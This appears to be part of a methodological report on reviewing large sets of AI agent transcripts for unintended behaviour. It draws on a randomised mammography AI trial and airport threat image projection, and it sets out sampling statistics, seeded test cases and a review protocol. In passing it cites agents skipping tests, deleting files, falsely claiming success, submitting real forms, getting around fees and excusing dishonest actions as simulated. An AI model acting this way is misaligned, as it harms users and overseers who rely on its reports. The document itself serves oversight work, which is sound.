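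Anthropic gives no rate for these wrong dismissals, and judging an environment isn't the same as judging a transcript. But the same habit could plausibly develop with transcripts. In the running example, 499 of the 517 flagged transcripts are harmless, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading the transcript would be right 96.5% of the time. The radiologists, by contrast, saw mostly correct suggestions. People may well learn to follow a screen that is usually right and ignore one that is usually wrong, and either habit will make them do badly on the exceptions.

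### The mammography trial

The strongest evidence that people can do better with AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Swedish breast screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report its main results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*.

In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other group, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system marked suspicious areas on the highest-scoring images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings.

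| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same false alarm rate. This is much better evidence than a laboratory test because the patients were real, cancers were rare and the women were randomly assigned to groups. Automation bias evidently didn't cancel out the benefit.

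The gain in detection may be smaller than it looks. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue, and some of these might never have caused harm. If the other 53 would all have become dangerous before the next screening, the AI group should have had far fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer, which could be due to chance. The trial also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

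In MASAI, a radiologist read every examination, so the AI did not filter any out. Examinations with low AI scores were read once instead of twice. A team could treat transcripts in the same way. In the running example, one person would read all 10,000, and a second would read the 517 that the screen flags. The first reader would find 15 problems and miss 5, of which 4.5 on average would be among the flagged transcripts. If the second reader catches 40% of those, the two would find 16.8 problems in total, in about 970 hours of reading. Having two people read everything would find 17 but take 1,840 hours.

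This works only if people have time to read every transcript once. They would for a set of 43 runs, and might for 10,000 short transcripts. For Anthropic's 481 million, the screen has to filter out most transcripts, and the MASAI result gives no assurance about the 472 million that the first stage set aside.

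## How to design a review of many transcripts

A team with 10,000 transcripts first has to decide what it wants to know. A small random sample can show roughly how common unintended behaviour is, but most of the problems will be in transcripts nobody read. To find individual cases, the team has to search the whole set. Dubois and colleagues recommend refining a general question into one about specific signs a reader can look for. In the running example, the team could ask, "In which of these transcripts did the agent break an instruction or change something outside its test environment, and how many did we probably miss?" Answering this takes both a search and a random sample.

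### What a clean sample means

Suppose reviewers read 500 of 10,000 transcripts, chosen at random. The full set has 20 problems, so the sample contains one on average, but there is a 36% chance that it contains none. Reviewers who catch 75% of the problems they read will find nothing about 47% of the time.

To work out what a clean result does rule out, let p be the prevalence and d the detection rate. Each transcript then has a chance of p × d of leading to a confirmed problem, and the chance that n transcripts lead to none is

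(1 − p × d)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n × p × d)

This falls to 5% when n × p × d is about 3. With 95% confidence, the prevalence after a clean result is therefore at most

3 ÷ (n × d)

For 500 transcripts and a detection rate of 75%, the upper limit is 0.8%, or 80 problems in the full set of 10,000. If the reviewers never missed a problem, the limit would be 60.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) makes a similar calculation for flaws in the tests that developers give agents, such as an answer left in a file the agent can read. In its calculation, ruling out a flaw in more than 5% of transcripts takes about 75 clean transcripts if people catch 80% of flaws, or 120 if an AI scanner catches 50%. The formula gives the same numbers. But a 5% limit would still allow 500 problems in the running example. Ruling out more than 20 would take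 2,000 clean transcripts and about 183 hours of reading.

"Clean" here means that no report turned out to be correct, since reviewers with a false alarm rate of 5% will still report about 25 of the 500 transcripts. The detection rate has to account for mistakes made when checking these reports. If the checker wrongly dismisses one real problem in ten, the detection rate falls from 75% to 67.5% and the limit rises to 0.9%.

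The limit is also much weaker for problems that are hard to spot. If reviewers catch only 10% of cases of a certain problem and find none in a sample of 500, it could still be present in up to 6% of transcripts, or 600 of the 10,000. A catch rate that low is plausible, since the programmers who checked an agent's code fixed the hardest silent defect only 8% of the time.

Finding one problem also gives only a rough estimate of the total. One confirmed problem in a sample of 500 transcripts suggests about 27 in the full set, but the 95% interval runs from 1 to about 150.

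None of this works unless the sample is random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking models' answers, separates what the checked answers establish by themselves from what random sampling adds. If a team picks 500 of 10,000 transcripts by hand, reviews them without error and finds no problems, the other 9,500 could in principle all contain problems.

### Choosing what to read

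Random sampling is a poor way to find rare problems. Suppose the agent had internet access in 2,000 of the transcripts, and these 2,000 contain 14 of the 20 problems. The table compares three ways to spend about 46 hours of reading.

| Transcripts read | Problems among them | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 1 | 0.8 |
| 400 with internet access, 100 without | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| All 517 flagged by the AI screen | 18 | 13.5 |

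The middle row is a risk-weighted sample. Risk weighting can help much more when problems are concentrated in a few tasks. Anthropic estimates that in about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that they were happening in a simulation. Early in training, the rate was 0.65% in certain tasks that involved using a computer or website. A random sample of 500 episodes from all of training would have only a 12% chance of including a case, while 500 early episodes from those tasks would include about three.

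A risk-weighted sample can give an estimate for the full set if the team chooses transcripts randomly within each group and weights the results. In the example, each reviewed transcript with internet access represents five, and each of the others represents 80. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of guidance files for agents, used this approach because its categories ranged from 5,266 items to about 247,000. However, the team learns little about a group from which it reviews only a small share. Even if the 100 reviewed transcripts without internet access show no problems, that group could still have up to 320.

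Problems can also cluster by task. One outside partner built all the evaluations behind Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, and four of the seven runs were repeats of one exercise. So after confirming a problem, a team should read the other transcripts from that task, but leave any problems it finds this way out of estimates based on the random sample.

Reading flagged transcripts finds by far the most problems, but it can't show how many the screen missed. Mohl and colleagues used two models to screen test transcripts for broken tools, and estimated that one caught 74% of the cases and the other 17%. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they were possible only because the team also reviewed some unflagged transcripts and weighted them to represent the unflagged ones they hadn't read.

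This takes a lot of reading when problems are rare. In the running example, a screen with a 5% false alarm rate leaves 9,483 transcripts unflagged, two of them with problems. Reading a random 1,000 of these takes 92 hours and has only a 15% chance of finding at least one of the two. If the team found none, it could put an upper limit of 38 on the number of problems the screen missed. Since the flagged transcripts contain 18 problems, the team could conclude only that the screen flags at least about a third of all problems. The check is still useful, because if the screen had missed 100 problems, the team would almost certainly find at least one in the sample.

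Could a team skip this reading and correct the number of flags with arithmetic? *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a model, allowing for the model's misses and false alarms. In its simplest form, the correction is

prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If reviewers flag 5.17% of 10,000 transcripts, with a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%, correcting for those rates gives the true figure of 0.2%, or 20 problems. But if the team thinks the false alarm rate is 4.9%, the corrected count is 32, and if it thinks the rate is 5.1%, the count is 8. Measuring that rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take more than 180,000 harmless transcripts. The correction is much more useful when problems are common.

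### Assigning the readers

The team should assign transcripts to readers at random and mix flagged and unflagged ones together, so readers don't know which are which. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding both the screen's output and the result the researchers expect.

Reviewers may go along with a model's label if they see it before making their own judgement. In part of *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, a researcher reviewed labels proposed by a model and changed only 8.4% in one set and 4.0% in another. The model may have been right most of the time, but the paper doesn't count the low rate of changes as evidence of reliability, because a proposed label can influence the person reviewing it.

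All readers also need the agent's full instructions on screen throughout and the same written rules about how much of each transcript to read.

### Seeded cases at airports

When a review finds no problems, the upper limit it can put on their prevalence depends on the reviewers' detection rate. Real problems are usually too rare for a review to measure that rate. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate needs about 100 confirmed problems. At a prevalence of 10%, finding that many means reading about 1,000 transcripts, which they struggled to do. At 0.2%, it would mean reading about 50,000. Adding transcripts with known problems to the sample avoids the need to find so many real ones.

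Airport software called threat image projection inserts fictitious threats into X-rays of real bags. It usually adds a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. If a screener reports a threat that turns out to be fake, the screener examines the X-ray again without it. If the reported threat isn't one of the fakes, staff search the bag. EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of the fakes.

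In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how well these scores measure performance. Their data covered 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects skill rather than luck. About 100 fakes per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals call for at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 fakes per person, depending on the period. The number needed rose because average scores rose, leaving less room for good screeners to stand out.

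The researchers also had results from 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more fakes also did better on these tests. But they caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. Scores on seeded cases therefore seem better for comparing people or tracking them over time than for estimating how many real threats they catch.

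One explanation is that the fake threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. These threats were easier to spot, but they raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Bags with little in them had a much larger effect, and excluding them lowered the detection rate by about ten points.

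Familiarity could also inflate the scores. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used libraries of about 1,000 images and replaced at least 10% of them each year, so screeners could see the same fake again. They couldn't tell whether scores rose because screeners improved or because they recognised the images. The researchers also had no usable false alarm rate, because screeners stop many bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid.

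### Seeding transcripts

The result on easy bags suggests that a seeded problem should be placed in a transcript as long and messy as the real ones. Almost anyone would find the skipped test in the invented 12-line transcript, so finding it there is weak evidence that a reviewer would find it on page 60 of a long one.

A team can edit a problem into a real transcript, but later pages may give it away. If the agent deletes a folder on page 60 and the folder is still there on page 80, a careful reader will suspect an edit. Letting the agent continue from the edited point avoids the contradiction. Another method is to change the task so that the agent misbehaves on its own. Mohl and colleagues did this to get examples for developing their scanners, but measured the finished scanners only on natural transcripts. Seeded cases are harder to avoid when measuring human reviewers at a prevalence of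 0.2%, but they will probably make the reviewers look somewhat better than they are.

The seeded cases also need to vary. Forty cases could cover eight kinds of problem, with five examples of each. The problems could include skipped tests, deleted files, false claims of success, and actions like those Anthropic reported in October, such as submitting a real form or getting around a fee.

Suppose readers find 28 of the 40 seeded cases, or 70%. The 95% interval is about 55% to 82%. At a detection rate of 55%, the limit after a clean random sample of 500 rises from 80 problems to about 110. Halving the width of the interval would take 160 seeded cases.

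This interval accounts only for chance, and the mix of cases could matter just as much. The readers might have found 18 of 20 easy cases and 10 of 20 hard ones. If three quarters of the real problems are hard, the detection rate for real problems would be 60%, not 70%. The team should report the results for each kind, even though five examples can reveal only very large differences.

Forty cases are also too few to judge individual readers. If four readers get ten cases each, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of a reader who finds seven is 40% to 89%.

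Readers who see the same seeded cases repeatedly will learn to recognise them, and an unusual date or file name may also give a case away. The team can ask readers afterwards which transcripts they thought were seeded, and replace the seeded ones they identified. It can give feedback at the end of each batch and then retire the seeded cases in that batch. Readers should report every problem, even if they think it is seeded, because they could be wrong.

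### A complete protocol

The following schedule uses two settings of the same AI screen. The lenient setting passes on nearly all the problems, and the ordinary setting picks out the transcripts that most deserve a second reader. It rests on these assumptions:

- The 10,000 transcripts contain 20 problems, each in a different transcript.
- The lenient setting flags 2,016 transcripts, with 19.6 of the problems on average. The ordinary setting flags 517 of these, with 18 problems.
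- A reader takes 5.5 minutes per transcript, detects 75% of problems and wrongly reports 5% of harmless transcripts.
- A second reader catches 40% of what the first one missed.
- Readers are equally good at finding problems that the screen flags and problems that it misses.
- A checker takes 15 minutes per report and is always right.
- Making a seeded case takes two hours.

The last two assumptions are guesses, and the costs don't include running the screen.

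| Step | Transcripts | Hours | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the seeded cases | 40 | 80 | |
| First reader: everything flagged at the lenient setting | 2,016 | 185 | 14.7 |
| Second reader: everything flagged at the ordinary setting | 517 | 47 | 1.8 |
| One reader: random sample of the unflagged transcripts | 1,000 | 92 | under 0.1 |
| Both readers: seeded cases | 40 | 7 | |
| Checker: every report | about 190 | 48 | |
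| Total | | about 460 | 16.5 |

The team would miss 3.5 problems on average. The screen would drop 0.4 of them, a single reader would miss another 0.4, and two readers would both miss the other 2.7. Having a second person read all 2,016 flagged transcripts would add about 137 hours and find less than 0.2 more problems.

The second reader works without seeing the first reader's verdict. Readers note anything that seems wrong before they open a checklist. The checker reads the whole transcript rather than just the reported line. The team runs the 40 seeded cases through the screen but sends all of them to the readers regardless of the result, so that it can measure the two stages separately.

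The reading itself takes about 330 hours, so four people who each read for four hours a day would finish in about 21 working days. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection, so two two-hour sessions a day seems sensible. The team should also watch for readers who speed up.

Suppose the team confirms 16 problems among the flagged transcripts and none in the unflagged sample. Under the assumptions, readers find about 84% of the problems in the flagged group, so they probably missed about three. Finding none in the sample is consistent with up to 32 more problems among the 7,984 unflagged transcripts. The team could therefore report 16 confirmed problems and a probable total of about 19, with an upper limit of about 50. A single problem in the unflagged sample would have represented about eight in the unflagged group, or 11 after allowing for missed problems.

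These results depend most on the readers' detection rate. If the transcripts are long and readers detect only 50% of problems, and the second reader catches a quarter of what the first missed, the same schedule finds 12 problems and misses 8. A detection rate this low should show up in the seeded cases. It would then make sense to give readers more time or shorter extracts before adding more readers.

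### A cheaper design

A smaller team could use only the screen's ordinary setting and have one person read the 517 flagged transcripts plus a random 300 of the others. It would not create seeded cases, so it would have to assume a detection rate rather than measure it.

| | Cheaper design | Complete protocol | One person reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, including checking | 88 | 460 | 1,045 |
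| Problems found | 13.5 | 16.5 | 15 |
| Problems missed | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Most that the screen could have dropped, if the unflagged sample is clean | 126 | 32 | |

The cheaper design is good enough for finding problems to fix. If 13 transcripts show agents skipping tests, the team can rewrite the instructions or lock the test files without finding the other cases. The design can also show whether a larger review is worthwhile. But it can't support a public statement that unintended behaviour is rare, because the screen could have missed over 100 cases, or nearly 200 if readers detect only half the problems.

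The complete protocol takes about 370 more hours and finds three more problems. The extra work is valuable mainly because it lets the team publish a problem rate, with a measured detection rate and an upper limit. The problem rate still isn't precise enough for close comparisons. If one model had 16 confirmed problems and another had 24, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Neither design is enough when even one missed case would be unacceptable. For example, a company that has to tell outside organisations whether its agents broke into their systems should search every transcript for traces a break-in would leave, such as outside web addresses, and compare the results with network records.

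### What to record

The review team should first list every run that took place, noting whether the review covered it and, if not, why. Such a list could have revealed the batch missing from Anthropic's July search. It should come from a separate source, such as the system that starts the runs, because a list made from the collected transcripts would omit any run whose transcript is missing. If a model chooses which transcripts to look up, the team should also log which ones the model opens.

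Seeded cases placed in the reviewers' queue can't reveal that a batch of transcripts never reached it. Covert tests at airports are a better model, because they test the whole checkpoint, including the manual searches. A team could set up a harmless run in which the agent is sure to break a rule, start it in the usual way, and see whether its transcript reaches the reviewers.

For each transcript, the team should keep:

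- the screen's score, even if it didn't flag the transcript, along with the model, instructions and setting used;
- the chance that the transcript had of entering the random sample, without which nobody can weight the results correctly;
- who read it, for how long and under which version of the rules;
- each reader's verdict before any discussion, and the reason for dismissing any report.

In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, the researchers saved a timestamp and a hash of the model's labels before comparing them with a person's. A hash is a short code that changes if the file does, so it can show that nobody adjusted the labels afterwards. A team could do the same with its readers' verdicts.

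If somebody later finds a problem that the review missed, these records will show whether the transcript was outside the search, the screen dropped it, a reader overlooked the problem or the checker dismissed the reader's report. If the search missed a batch, the team should run a new search, and if the screen dropped the transcript, the team should improve the screen. If the checker wrongly dismissed a report, the team should reread the other reports dismissed for the same reason.
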